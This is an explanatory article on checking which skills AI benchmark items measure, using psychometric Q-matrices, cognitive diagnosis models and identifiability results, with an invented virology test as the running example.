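# Validating which skills AI benchmark items measure

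## Items, skills and the table that links them

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each question comes with a stated or implied claim about the skill needed to answer it, and people read the final score as a measure of that skill. Educational testing also depends on such claims, because a teacher can learn from a wrong answer in arithmetic only by knowing which operations the sum requires. Since the 1980s, psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, have recorded these claims in a table called a Q-matrix. They have also developed statistical methods for finding and correcting wrong entries in the table.

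The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, illustrates how much these claims can vary. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that its questions cover laboratory methods and experimental troubleshooting, and that a score reflects "practical virology knowledge" but does not directly assess laboratory execution. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as a test of practical troubleshooting assistance for wet-lab experiments, meaning physical work with cells, chemicals and equipment. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) labels a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio "wet lab capabilities".

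Suppose one such question describes a failed virus culture and offers several possible causes. A virologist might pick the right one from lab experience. Someone without that experience might pick it from textbook knowledge, and if that is enough, "wet lab capabilities" is the wrong label for the question. Reflection AI's model Beam scored 52% on the 107 text-only questions of the test's latest version, against 21.1% for human experts. Whether Beam is better than virologists at troubleshooting depends on which skills those questions require.

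OpenAI's model card includes a second set of questions, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The answers to the troubleshooting questions were meant to be "known only to people who have tried the protocol themselves". Every AI model in the comparison beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert, who scored 63%, although none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. The AI models had never tried a protocol, and leaked answers are unlikely because the questions were unpublished. The models presumably found the answers by reading, reasoning or eliminating wrong options. If so, some of the questions did not require hands-on experience, at least for AI models.

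### The Q-matrix

An item is one question or task in a test or benchmark, scored as right or wrong. A skill is an unobserved ability that someone claims an item requires; psychometricians usually call it an "attribute". The response matrix is a table showing which test-takers answered which items correctly. A skill profile lists the skills that a test-taker, human or AI model, has and lacks. Each extra skill doubles the number of possible profiles, so two skills allow four profiles and twenty allow more than a million.

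The Q-matrix has a row for each item and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the item requires the skill and 0 if it does not. *GDINA* (Ma and de la Torre, 2020), a guide to software for analysing tests that have a Q-matrix, credits the table to Kikumi Tatsuoka (1983). Her best-known application broke fraction subtraction into eight skills, such as converting a whole number to a fraction. In a smaller example from *Cognitive Diagnosis Models in R* (George and Robitzsch, 2015), the item 3 + 5 × 4 requires adding small numbers, multiplying small numbers and knowing that multiplication comes first, so its row has three 1s. A student who can add and multiply but doesn't know the order rule may well answer 32.

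Here is an invented Q-matrix for a virology test with four items and two skills.

| Item | Textbook knowledge | Troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the type of cell that a given virus infects | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Say why a cell culture turned cloudy overnight | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Explain why a test for a virus came out blank on a sample that contains it | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Find the missing step in a laboratory protocol | 0 | 1 |

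George and Robitzsch emphasise that experts write the entries before anyone looks at the responses. They base these judgements on a theory of how people solve the items. The table above contains eight such judgements, and a reader may disagree with one or two.

### From skills to answers

A cognitive diagnosis model is a statistical model that infers skill profiles from a response matrix and a Q-matrix. The simplest common one is the DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". An "and" gate is a circuit that switches on only when all its inputs are on. Similarly, under the DINA model, a test-taker should solve an item only if they have every skill it requires.

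For one test-taker and one item, let α₁, α₂ and so on up to α_K be 1 for each skill that the test-taker has and 0 for each that the test-taker lacks. Let q₁, q₂ and so on up to q_K be the item's row in the Q-matrix. The ideal response is

η = α₁^(q₁) × α₂^(q₂) × … × α_K^(q_K)

A skill that the item does not require has the exponent 0 and contributes a factor of 1, whether or not the test-taker has it (the formula takes 0⁰ as 1). A required skill contributes 1 if the test-taker has it and 0 if not, so lacking even one required skill makes the whole product 0.

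Real answers are noisier than this, so each item has two error rates. Its slip, s, is the chance of failing the item despite having all the required skills, and its guess, g, is the chance of solving it while lacking at least one. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

which comes to 1 − s when η is 1 and to g when η is 0. Take a test-taker with textbook knowledge but no troubleshooting skill, and some invented slip and guess rates:

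| Item | Slip | Guess | Ideal response | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1¹ × 0⁰ = 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1⁰ × 0¹ = 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1¹ × 0¹ = 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1⁰ × 0¹ = 0 | 0.25 |

This test-taker gets 1.55 items right on average. The textbook knowledge does not help on item 3, because the DINA model gives no credit for having only half of the required skills.

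In practice, an analyst has the answers and must infer the profile from them. Suppose a test-taker solves items 1, 2 and 4 and fails item 3. Under the usual assumption of local independence, answers to different items are independent once the profile is fixed, so the analyst can multiply the probabilities of the four answers for each profile. If all four profiles are equally common beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an 82% probability that this test-taker has the troubleshooting skill. Two correct answers on items that supposedly need troubleshooting outweigh the failure on item 3, but the 82% figure depends on the Q-matrix being correct.

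George and Robitzsch prefer to treat a high sum of the slip and guess rates as a sign that the listed skills predict the answers poorly. They advise against reading the rates as measures of carelessness and luck, despite their names. Junker and Sijtsma (2000), in *Cognitive Assessment Models with Few Assumptions, and Connections with Nonparametric IRT*, suggest that real slipping and guessing may be the least important reason for unexpected answers. The item may be poorly worded, the Q-matrix may be wrong, or test-takers may have solved the item another way.

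In an experiment by Sijtsma and Verweij, children seem to have solved some tasks without the skill being tested. The 417 schoolchildren learned how neighbouring objects in a series compared in length, size or weight, and then had to work out how a pair they had not seen together compared. The researchers also asked for explanations, and under the strictest scoring an answer counted only if the child had reasoned it out. Every child scored zero by that standard on the tasks with four and five disks. The disks differed so visibly that children seem to have compared them by eye. If the researchers had recorded only right and wrong answers, as benchmarks usually do, they would have credited those children with a reasoning skill they hadn't used.

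### Partial credit and continuous ability

The all-or-nothing rule is often too strict. Someone who knows virology well but troubleshoots badly may do better on item 3 than someone with neither skill. De la Torre (2011), in *The Generalized DINA Model Framework*, relaxed the rule in what is now the standard general model, G-DINA. For an item that requires two skills its basic form is

P(correct) = δ₀ + δ₁α₁ + δ₂α₂ + δ₁₂α₁α₂

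Here δ₀ is the chance of success with neither skill, δ₁ and δ₂ are what each skill adds alone, and δ₁₂ is the extra effect of having both. Items that require more skills have more terms of the same kind. If item 3 had the values 0.10, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.30, in that order, textbook knowledge alone would give a 40% chance of success, troubleshooting alone 20%, and both together 80%. Setting δ₁ and δ₂ to zero gives the DINA model, with δ₀ as the guess and δ₀ + δ₁₂ as 1 minus the slip.

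The full G-DINA model has more values to estimate than the DINA model: eight instead of two for an item with three required skills. G-DINA also covers DINO, the opposite of DINA, in which any one of the listed skills is enough. DINO may better describe a troubleshooting question that can be answered from either experience or textbook knowledge alone. Neither skill is strictly required for such an item, but a 1 in the Q-matrix doesn't show this.

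Item response theory, the older and more widely used family of models, does without a list of skills. In its usual form it places each test-taker on a single continuous scale of ability, θ, and gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around this point. With a = 1.5, the chance is 82% one unit above the difficulty and 18% one unit below. *Item Response Theory* (Sijtsma and Junker, 2006) gives the general assumptions as local independence and a chance of success that never falls as ability rises. Some versions model several abilities at once, but a single scale is more common.

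Such a model can fit the data well without showing which skills the items measure. The Rasch model, a version in which all items have equal discrimination, fitted six of the nine tasks in the schoolchildren's data very well. But as Junker and Sijtsma point out, a position on one scale can't show whether a child reasons well about length but not weight, or loses track when a third comparison has to stay in memory. To study those questions, they wrote a Q-matrix with six skills for the same tasks. Similarly, item response theory can rank AI models on a virology test, but someone still has to work out which skills the ranking reflects.

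### Two kinds of wrong entry

An omitted skill is a 0 in the Q-matrix for a skill the item requires, and a superfluous skill is a 1 for a skill the item does not require. Psychometricians also call these errors underspecification and overspecification, the terms used in *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts* (2021). The two errors distort the results in different ways.

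Suppose item 3 requires both skills but the Q-matrix lists only textbook knowledge. Everyone with textbook knowledge then counts as having all the skills the item requires. If the four profiles are equally common, half of those people lack the troubleshooting skill and solve the item 10% of the time, while the other half solve it 80% of the time. Together they succeed 45% of the time, so an analyst who knows the profiles from other items would estimate a slip of 55% when the true value is 20%. A test-taker who fails the item because they lack troubleshooting skill will tend to appear to lack textbook knowledge, and the item no longer provides direct evidence about troubleshooting.

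Now suppose the table has a superfluous 1 under troubleshooting for item 1, which requires only textbook knowledge. Three of the four profiles then count as unequipped, including the one with only textbook knowledge, which solves the item 95% of the time. Including that profile raises the estimated guessing rate from 20% to 45%. Each success on item 1 is also wrongly counted as evidence of troubleshooting skill, and each failure as evidence against it.

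Rupp and Templin (2008), in *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, found both patterns in a study of the DINA model. They took a Q-matrix that covered all 15 possible combinations of four skills and changed one entry for each item. Removing a skill from an item inflated its slip, and adding one inflated its guess. The model also misclassified many test-takers whose profiles contained skill combinations that the changes had deleted from the table. Inflated error rates may help an auditor find the faulty row. Responses can single out the right table only if the model is identifiable, meaning that only one set of model values could have produced the distribution of responses.

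If a troubleshooting item really tests recall, its row contains both errors, because it wrongly includes troubleshooting and omits textbook knowledge. If this is true of items 2 and 4 in the invented test, correcting their rows while keeping the same slip and guess rates lowers the probability that the test-taker who solved items 1, 2 and 4 has the troubleshooting skill from 82% to 19%.

### Category labels as hypotheses

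Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the extent to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the target. The paper's 29 expert reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, and found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. The paper also describes how abilities that nobody meant to test affect scores. In Q-matrix terms, these abilities are omitted skills. About a fifth of the benchmarks required specific output formats, which can be hard for AI models to produce, and in tests of commonsense reasoning it is difficult to separate reasoning from what the AI model already knows.

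Few benchmarks come with a Q-matrix, but most have a title or category headings. A heading such as "wet lab capabilities" over a block of items works like a column of 1s, marking every item in the block as requiring that skill. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. A heading is better treated as a hypothesis about what the items require, because whoever chose it usually went by subject matter, and two items on the same subject can require quite different skills. The mathematics benchmark MATH sorts its problems into seven types. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, divided its hardest problems into 28 finer groups by text similarity, but AI models' answers still led them to revise some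 of the links between items and skills.

Two tests in OpenAI's model card give some evidence against one such hypothesis. Both are labeled "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". Every AI model beat the 80th-percentile expert on the multiple-choice set, but every model fell below the 80th-percentile expert on TroubleshootingBench, which asks for short written answers about 52 unpublished laboratory protocols. The comparison isn't clean, because the experts and the questions differed. Still, if one skill determined success on both tests, the models should have placed roughly the same relative to experts on each.

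Researchers disagree about what would make the hypothesis true. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. Denny Borsboom's requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. This is perhaps the most natural reading of a Q-matrix, but Freiesleben finds it hard to defend for language models, since research into their inner workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben prefers the oldest account, by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955), in which an attribute gets its meaning from a network of relations to other attributes and to observations. An auditor may not need to settle the dispute, because under all three accounts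 the claim that an item requires troubleshooting gives some reason to expect that test-takers who fail other troubleshooting tasks will tend to fail this one too. The auditor can use a response matrix to check whether they do.

Some of these claims matter in practice because developers and regulators set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards or other action. OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert score on TroubleshootingBench, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold, and describes the questions as relying on tacit procedural knowledge. If textbook recall were enough to answer them, an AI model could pass the threshold without the skill that caused the concern. If the questions also required an unrelated skill, a model that had the skill of concern could still score below the threshold.

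## When responses can reveal the right mapping

Collecting more responses will not always expose a wrong entry in a Q-matrix, because two different Q-matrices can predict exactly the same responses. Statisticians study when this happens by assuming the analyst has unlimited data, meaning the exact probability of every possible pattern of right and wrong answers. A model is identifiable if only one Q-matrix and one set of slip rates, guess rates and profile shares fit those probabilities. A profile's share is the fraction of test-takers who have that skill profile.

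The main results are theorems, but they apply to a real test only as far as the DINA model describes how test-takers answer. AI models may not answer benchmark questions that way.

### Three conditions for the DINA model

Suppose first that the Q-matrix is known and correct, so that the analyst needs to find only the rates and the shares. Two statisticians, Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that the DINA model is then identifiable exactly when the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

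1. Each skill has at least one item that requires that skill and no other.
2. At least three items require each skill.
3. If one sets aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills have the same column in the remaining rows.

If a test breaks any of these conditions, it has rates or shares that no amount of data can determine. The theorem also assumes that people with all the required skills do better on every item than people without them, and that every skill profile occurs among the test-takers.

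The invented virology test in the previous section breaks the second condition, because only items 1 and 3 require textbook knowledge. Here are two descriptions of one group of test-takers:

| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with textbook knowledge | 50% | 40% |
| Guess rate on item 1 | 0.20 | 0.325 |
| Slip rate on item 3 | 0.20 | 0.025 |

In both descriptions, the other rates keep their earlier values, half of the test-takers can troubleshoot, and the two skills are independent. Each of the 16 possible response patterns is as likely under one description as under the other. In both, for example, 57.5% of test-takers solve item 1, and 39% of those who can troubleshoot solve both items 1 and 3. Infinitely many other descriptions would give the same probabilities, so even unlimited responses would not be enough to determine how many test-takers had textbook knowledge.

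A test of one skill, the simplest case, needs at least three items because with fewer, the data supply too few numbers to estimate the unknowns. Two items have four response patterns, whose probabilities must sum to 1, so the data supply three independent numbers. The analyst must estimate five unknowns: two slip rates, two guess rates and the share of test-takers with the skill. A third item raises both counts to seven. The virology test needs one more item that requires only textbook knowledge.

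The first condition ensures that different skill profiles produce different ideal responses. Suppose every troubleshooting item also required textbook knowledge. Under the DINA model, someone who could troubleshoot but lacked textbook knowledge would have an ideal response of 0 on every item, just like someone with neither skill. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, constructed such a case with 20 items and three skills, where no item required the third skill alone. They computed the probability of each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) response patterns under two alternative Q-matrices with different profile shares. The largest difference from the true model's probabilities was smaller than the computer's rounding error.

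The third condition fails if two skills always appear together in the remaining rows. In an example from the 2017 paper, item 1 requires one skill, item 2 requires the other, and items 3 to 10 require both. The last eight items show who has both skills, but they can't separate people who have only one from people who have neither. Only items 1 and 2 can help with that, and they give four equations for five unknowns.

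Gu and Xu simulated 200 test-takers for this example, with a true guess rate of 0.2 on every item. One best-fitting solution had guess rates of 0.168 and 0.201 for the first two items, and another had 0.256 and 0.107. Both had exactly the same likelihood, which is the probability of the observed responses under the model. The problem was just as bad with 100,000 test-takers, where one solution had 0.199 and 0.201 and another had 0.321 and 0.046. Within each pair of solutions, the slip rates and the other eight guess rates were the same, so the ambiguity affected only part of the model.

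A test of eight skills needs only 12 items to meet all three conditions. But many real Q-matrices fail the first condition, and *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models* says that practical ones rarely satisfy it.

*Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) reports that only three of the 20 items in Tatsuoka's fraction-subtraction test require a single skill, too few to cover the test's eight skills. By contrast, the grammar section of the ECPE, an English examination for advanced learners, has at least three single-skill items for each of its three skills. Benchmarks made of long tasks probably resemble the fraction test, since a long task tends to require several skills at once.

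### Recovering the table itself

An auditor usually can't assume that the Q-matrix is correct. In the 2018 paper, Gu and Xu proved that the same three conditions are necessary and sufficient even when the Q-matrix is also unknown. If the true Q-matrix meets them, unlimited responses determine the rates, the shares and the entries of the matrix, except for the order of its columns. The analyst needs to know how many skills there are, but not any of the entries.

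Gu and Xu also tried this on simulated tests with five items and two skills. They generated responses from 100,000 test-takers and fitted 121 candidate Q-matrices to them. One true Q-matrix, which was the same as that of the virology test with its extra textbook item except for the order of the rows, had the highest likelihood of the candidates. When only one item in the true Q-matrix required one of the skills, many wrong Q-matrices had a higher likelihood than the true one.

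When the conditions hold and the analyst limits the complexity of the candidate tables, the chance of choosing a wrong table falls exponentially as the number of test-takers grows. The rate depends on how closely the best wrong table's predictions can match those of the true one.

The conditions are hard to use in an audit because they apply to the true table, which nobody has seen. If items 2 and 4 of the five-item virology test really test recall, then four items require only textbook knowledge, and only item 3 requires troubleshooting. The designer's table passes all three checks, but the true table fails the first two. A Q-matrix can therefore pass the checks because some of its entries are wrong.

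### When a skill profile is missing

Both theorems assume that every skill profile occurs among the test-takers, which means all four profiles when there are two skills. This assumption often fails in education, where one skill may be a prerequisite for another. *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (Gu and Xu, 2019) analyzes such cases.

Let skill 1 be textbook knowledge and skill 2 troubleshooting, and suppose that nobody has skill 2 without skill 1. Compare the ideal responses to an item under two possible mappings:

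| Profile | Does it occur? | Item requires only skill 2 | Item requires both skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Skill 1 only | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Both skills | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Skill 2 only | No | 1 | 0 |

The mappings make different predictions only for test-takers who have skill 2 alone, and there are none. If the item has a slip probability of 0.10 and a guess probability of 0.25, test-takers with both skills solve it 90% of the time and everyone else solves it 25% of the time, whichever mapping is right. Adding more test-takers with the same three profiles would not show which mapping is right, so the auditor would have to find some who can troubleshoot without textbook knowledge.

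The responses still provide information about other entries. Test-takers with only textbook knowledge tend to solve items that require only that knowledge and fail items that require troubleshooting, so the auditor can tell those items apart. More generally, Gu and Xu proved that under suitably adapted conditions, responses narrow the Q-matrix down to a group of equivalent tables that differ only in whether a row that lists a skill also lists its prerequisites.

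When some skill profiles don't exist, responses can leave many Q-matrix entries undetermined. Gu and Xu's example is the ECPE grammar section. Templin and Hoffman analyzed data from 2,922 examinees and found evidence that people master the section's three skills in a fixed order. If the order is strict, only four of the eight profiles exist. A count through the test's published Q-matrix shows that responses then can't determine 31 of its 84 entries under the DINA model.

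AI models' skills also tend to be correlated. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used AI models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects, to estimate one ability for STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and another for the rest. The correlation between the two was 0.965. As a rough illustration, suppose that both abilities are normally distributed and that a model counts as having a skill if it is above the median. Only about 4% of models would then have just the STEM skill, and about 4% would have just the other.

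The study also found that two abilities predicted held-out responses better than one, so the correlation is probably not perfect. Mixed profiles may well exist among AI models, but an auditor would have to rely on a few unusual models to settle some entries. Skills narrower than "STEM" might separate more or less often.

Missing profiles can even hide a completely wrong label. Suppose again that items 2 and 4 of the five-item virology test really test recall. Test-takers with textbook knowledge tend to solve items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and those without it tend to fail them. The designer's table can still fit these responses perfectly if every test-taker has either both skills or neither. So when an analyst finds that two skills almost always occur together, the skills may actually go together in these test-takers, or the items under the two headings may measure the same skill. The responses alone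 can't show which explanation is right.

### Generic identifiability and partial credit

The theorems above concern strict identifiability, which must hold for every set of rates and shares. Generic identifiability is weaker because it allows exceptions with measure zero, meaning that a randomly chosen set of values would almost never be one.

Gu and Xu illustrate the difference with four items, two that require only the first skill and two that require only the second. This test breaks the three-item rule, but it is generically identifiable under the DINA model. Let p₁₀ be the share of test-takers with only the first skill, p₀₁ the share with only the second, and p₁₁ and p₀₀ the shares with both and neither. Unlimited data then determine everything unless

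p₁₀ × p₀₁ = p₀₀ × p₁₁

which is true exactly when the two skills are independent. Gu (2022), in *Blessing of Dependence*, extended this to tests with more skills, in which each item requires one skill and each skill has exactly two items. If the skills are related, success on items for one skill carries some information about the other, which makes up for the missing third item. Some correlation between AI models' skills may thus be useful, as long as every profile still occurs.

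Rare exceptions can still make estimates from finite samples less accurate. Gu and Xu drew 100 random sets of rates and shares for the four-item test and estimated each from up to 100,000 simulated test-takers. The errors shrank as the samples grew, but much more slowly for the sets in which the two skills were close to independent.

The conditions also change under G-DINA, the general model that gives partial credit. With an unknown Q-matrix, even generic identifiability requires at least three items per skill, but single-skill items are no longer necessary. Gu and Xu proved that it is enough to have two separate groups of items, each with a different item representing each skill, plus, for each skill, at least one further item that requires it. The representative items may require other skills too. With partial credit, someone who has one of two required skills usually has a different chance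 of success from someone with neither, so an item that combines skills still provides information about each. G-DINA is therefore more promising than DINA for benchmarks of composite tasks.

Superfluous skills need extra care under G-DINA because adding one to an item's row never makes the unpenalised fit worse. If an item requires only textbook knowledge, a row that also lists troubleshooting can predict the same responses, with δ₂ and δ₁₂ set to zero. *A Joint MLE Approach to Large-Scale Structured Latent Attribute Analysis* (Gu and Xu, 2020) uses a similar example to show that the theory needs a cap on the number of 1s in each row. In practice, analysts can penalise extra 1s or remove skills that seem to have no effect.

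### Relabelling and rotation

Even an identifiable model doesn't determine which skill each column represents. Swapping the textbook and troubleshooting columns of the virology table, along with the two skills in every profile, leaves the probability of each response pattern unchanged. Gu calls this issue "inevitable but trivial", which is fair for a statistician studying the table's structure, but a benchmark audit is largely about which skills the columns represent.

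Responses might show that items 2 and 4 share a requirement that item 1 lacks, but they can't show that this requirement is troubleshooting. It might be the ability to follow a long description of an experiment, if the same test-takers have both abilities. In the 2019 paper, Gu and Xu say that the number of skills and their real-world meanings are usually known from the context, and their proofs assume this. Identifiability therefore does not show that a recovered skill is correctly named. Evidence for the name has to come from outside the response matrix, such as from performance on real laboratory work.

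Models with several continuous abilities and no Q-matrix have a more serious problem, called rotation. With two abilities, item response theory usually takes the form

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the test-taker's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on them, and d reflects its difficulty. Suppose an item has discriminations (1, 0), so that it draws only on the first ability, and an AI model has abilities (2, 1). The sum a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ is 2. Now rotate the axes so that the item has discriminations (0.6, 0.8) and the AI model has abilities (0.4, 2.2). The sum is 0.24 + 1.76, which is again 2. If the analyst rotates every item and every AI model in the same way, all the predictions stay the same, but an item that drew on one ability now draws on two.

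*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) explains that the zero point and unit of each ability are also arbitrary. Analysts can fix both by convention without changing which abilities an item draws on, but rotating the ability axes changes which skills the item appears to require. Cognitive diagnosis models largely avoid this problem because they treat each skill as present or absent, which leaves no continuous axes to rotate.

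*SkillEval* (2026) shows how unstable such abilities can be for AI models. It repeatedly trained IRTNet, a neural version of item response theory with many abilities and no named skills, and found that the average correlation between ability profiles from different runs was about zero. Even after the best possible rotation of one run onto another, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.43, so rotation was not the only cause. SkillEval's own model, which uses a fixed Q-matrix to tie each ability to a named skill, reached 0.96 across five runs. The fixed Q-matrix makes the results repeatable, and it would do so even if it were wrong.

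### When tests, test-takers and skills all grow

The theorems on the DINA model assume that the numbers of items and skills stay fixed while the number of test-takers grows. An analyst can then learn the rates and shares, but can never be certain of an individual's profile, however many other people take the test. AI benchmarks may have thousands of items and require dozens of skills, and evaluators usually care about the profile of a particular AI model.

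In the 2020 paper, Gu and Xu addressed this setting by estimating every test-taker's profile together with the Q-matrix. They let the numbers of test-takers and items grow without limit, and allowed the number of skills to grow too. Under their assumptions, the share of wrong rows in the estimated Q-matrix and the share of wrong profiles both fall to zero, apart from the order of the columns. The result holds for both DINA and the general models. Its assumptions, in words, are:

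- The number of test-takers grows fast enough compared with the number of items, and the number of skills grows slowly enough.
- No item has a chance of success too close to 0 or 1 for any profile.
- On each item, profiles that should differ in their chance of success do so by a large enough margin.
- Single-skill items for each skill make up a large enough share of the test. A fixed number of them may not suffice as the test grows.
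- No item requires more than some fixed number of skills.
- Every skill profile occurs, and none is far rarer than it would be if all profiles were equally common.

If the number of skills and these margins stay constant, the error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of items. Apart from a logarithmic factor, four times as many items would about halve it. The bound on wrong rows also weakens as the rarest profile becomes rarer.

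The last assumption is hard to meet when there are many skills. Liu and colleagues cite the theorem in support of their method, but their 28 skills allow about 268 million profiles and they had 2,765 AI models, so nearly all the profiles must be missing. Their estimates may still be good, but the theorem can't guarantee it. Even where the theorem applies, it concerns the overall share of errors. A 1% error rate on a 1,000-item benchmark would still leave ten wrong rows, and an auditor might care about those ten.

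### A checklist for benchmark designers

Some studies already apply such conditions. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) estimates a Q-matrix for a reading program with an algorithm that rejects any candidate matrix containing an item with no skills or a skill with fewer than three items. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) applies all three DINA conditions to 2,000 Q-matrices written by language models. It treats agreement with a reference Q-matrix as a separate question.

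A benchmark designer could use the checks below, illustrated with the original four-item virology test. The first three need only the Q-matrix, and Gu and Xu have published code for them. The others require knowledge of the test-takers and the items.

| Check | Virology test |
|---|---|
| Does each skill have an item that requires it alone? | Yes: item 1 for textbook knowledge, items 2 and 4 for troubleshooting |
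| Do at least three items require each skill? | No: only items 1 and 3 require textbook knowledge |
| With one single-skill item per skill set aside, are all the columns different? | Yes |
| For every pair of skills, do some test-takers have the first without the second, and others the second without the first? | Unknown until the designer looks for such test-takers |
| Does the table still pass if the doubtful entries are wrong? | No: if items 2 and 4 test recall, only item 3 requires troubleshooting |
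| Does evidence from outside the responses support the name of each skill? | No: the names rest on the designer's judgement |

The fourth check is only a minimum, because the theorems require every combination of skills, not just every pair. If a benchmark fails only the first check, the designer can write single-skill items, or use a general model such as G-DINA if the table meets that model's conditions.

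## How wrong mappings are detected, and how the methods fare on simulated data

The theorems in the previous section assume unlimited data. Analysts who check a real Q-matrix have only the experts' table and the answers of a few hundred or a few thousand test-takers. Most methods first fit a cognitive diagnosis model with the experts' table to estimate who has which skills. They then check, item by item, whether a different row for that item would predict the answers better. Every item must require at least one skill, so with K skills there are 2^K − 1 possible rows, or 31 for five skills.

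Consider an item that requires only skill 1. Test-takers who have the skill solve it 90% of the time, and those who don't have it solve it 20% of the time. Half of the test-takers have skill 1, and half have skill 2. Suppose for now that the analyst knows everyone's skill profile.

### The delta method

Jimmy de la Torre proposed an early method in 2008 for the DINA model. For each possible row, it computes

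δ = P(correct, with every skill in the row) − P(correct, with at least one of them missing)

This equals 1 − s − g, where s and g are the item's slip and guess rates under that row. The example item's correct row gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the two skills are independent, the row that names only skill 2 gives 0, because people with and without skill 2 do equally well. The row that names both skills gives about 0.47, because the group counted as lacking a required skill now includes people with skill 1 alone, who usually succeed.

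An exhaustive search computes δ for every row and picks the highest. A sequential search starts from the best single-skill row and adds skills one at a time while each addition raises δ by more than a small cut-off. According to *An Iterative Method for Empirically-Based Q-Matrix Validation* (Terzi and de la Torre, 2018), these searches tend to select unnecessary skills, partly because the estimates come from a table that may be wrong.

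Terzi and de la Torre proposed a simpler version. It computes δ only for the single-skill rows, divides each value by the largest, and lists every skill whose ratio exceeds 0.5. The analyst then refits the model with the new table and repeats these steps until the table stops changing. In one of their examples, an item required skills 1 and 2, but the table listed only skill 1. The δ values were 0.40 for skill 1, 0.29 for skill 2 and at most 0.05 for the rest. The ratio for skill 2 was 0.73, so the method added it to the table.

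All these versions assume the DINA model's all-or-nothing rule and a known number of skills. They also need most of the table to be right at the start.

### The discrimination index

De la Torre and Chia-Yi Chiu later extended the idea to G-DINA, the general model that gives partial credit. Their discrimination index is the variance in success rates between the groups of test-takers that a row distinguishes:

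ς² = Σ π × (P − P̄)²

Here π is a group's share of the test-takers, P is its success rate and P̄ is the average success rate. A row with one skill distinguishes two groups, and a row with two skills distinguishes four.

For the example item, the correct row splits the test-takers into halves with success rates of 0.9 and 0.2. Each half is 0.35 away from the average of 0.55, so the index is 0.35² = 0.1225. If the skills are independent, the row with only skill 2 produces two halves that both have a success rate of 0.55, so its index is 0.

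Now suppose that 90% of the test-takers have both skills or neither. Of the people with skill 2, 90% also have skill 1, so their success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The success rate of people without skill 2 is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. Each half's rate is 0.28 from the average, so the wrong row has an index of 0.0784, which is 64% of the correct row's.

| Row | δ, independent skills | δ, correlated skills | Index, independent skills | Index, correlated skills |
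|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 1 only (correct) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| Skill 2 only | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.0784 |
| Both skills | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |

The row with every skill always has the highest index, so the analyst divides each row's index by that maximum to get the proportion of variance it explains. The method then picks the simplest row whose proportion exceeds a cut-off, usually 95%. This removes the superfluous skill in the last line of the table. It also rejects the row that names only skill 2, but correlation makes the margin much smaller. In practice, analysts don't know the skill profiles and have to estimate them with the table they are checking, so errors in the estimates may eliminate the remaining margin.

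Correlation between skills causes more trouble for Terzi and de la Torre's version of the delta method. In the correlated case, the ratio for skill 2 is 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.8, which is above their cut-off of 0.5. The method would therefore add an unnecessary skill even if the analyst knew every profile. It would do the same whenever more than 75% of test-takers had both skills or neither.

Omitted skills are also harder to find when skills are correlated. Item 3 of the invented virology test requires both textbook knowledge and troubleshooting. If the two skills are independent, a row that lists only textbook knowledge explains a third of the variance. If 90% of test-takers have both skills or neither, the same row explains 82%. Under the DINA model, these proportions don't depend on the slip and guess rates.

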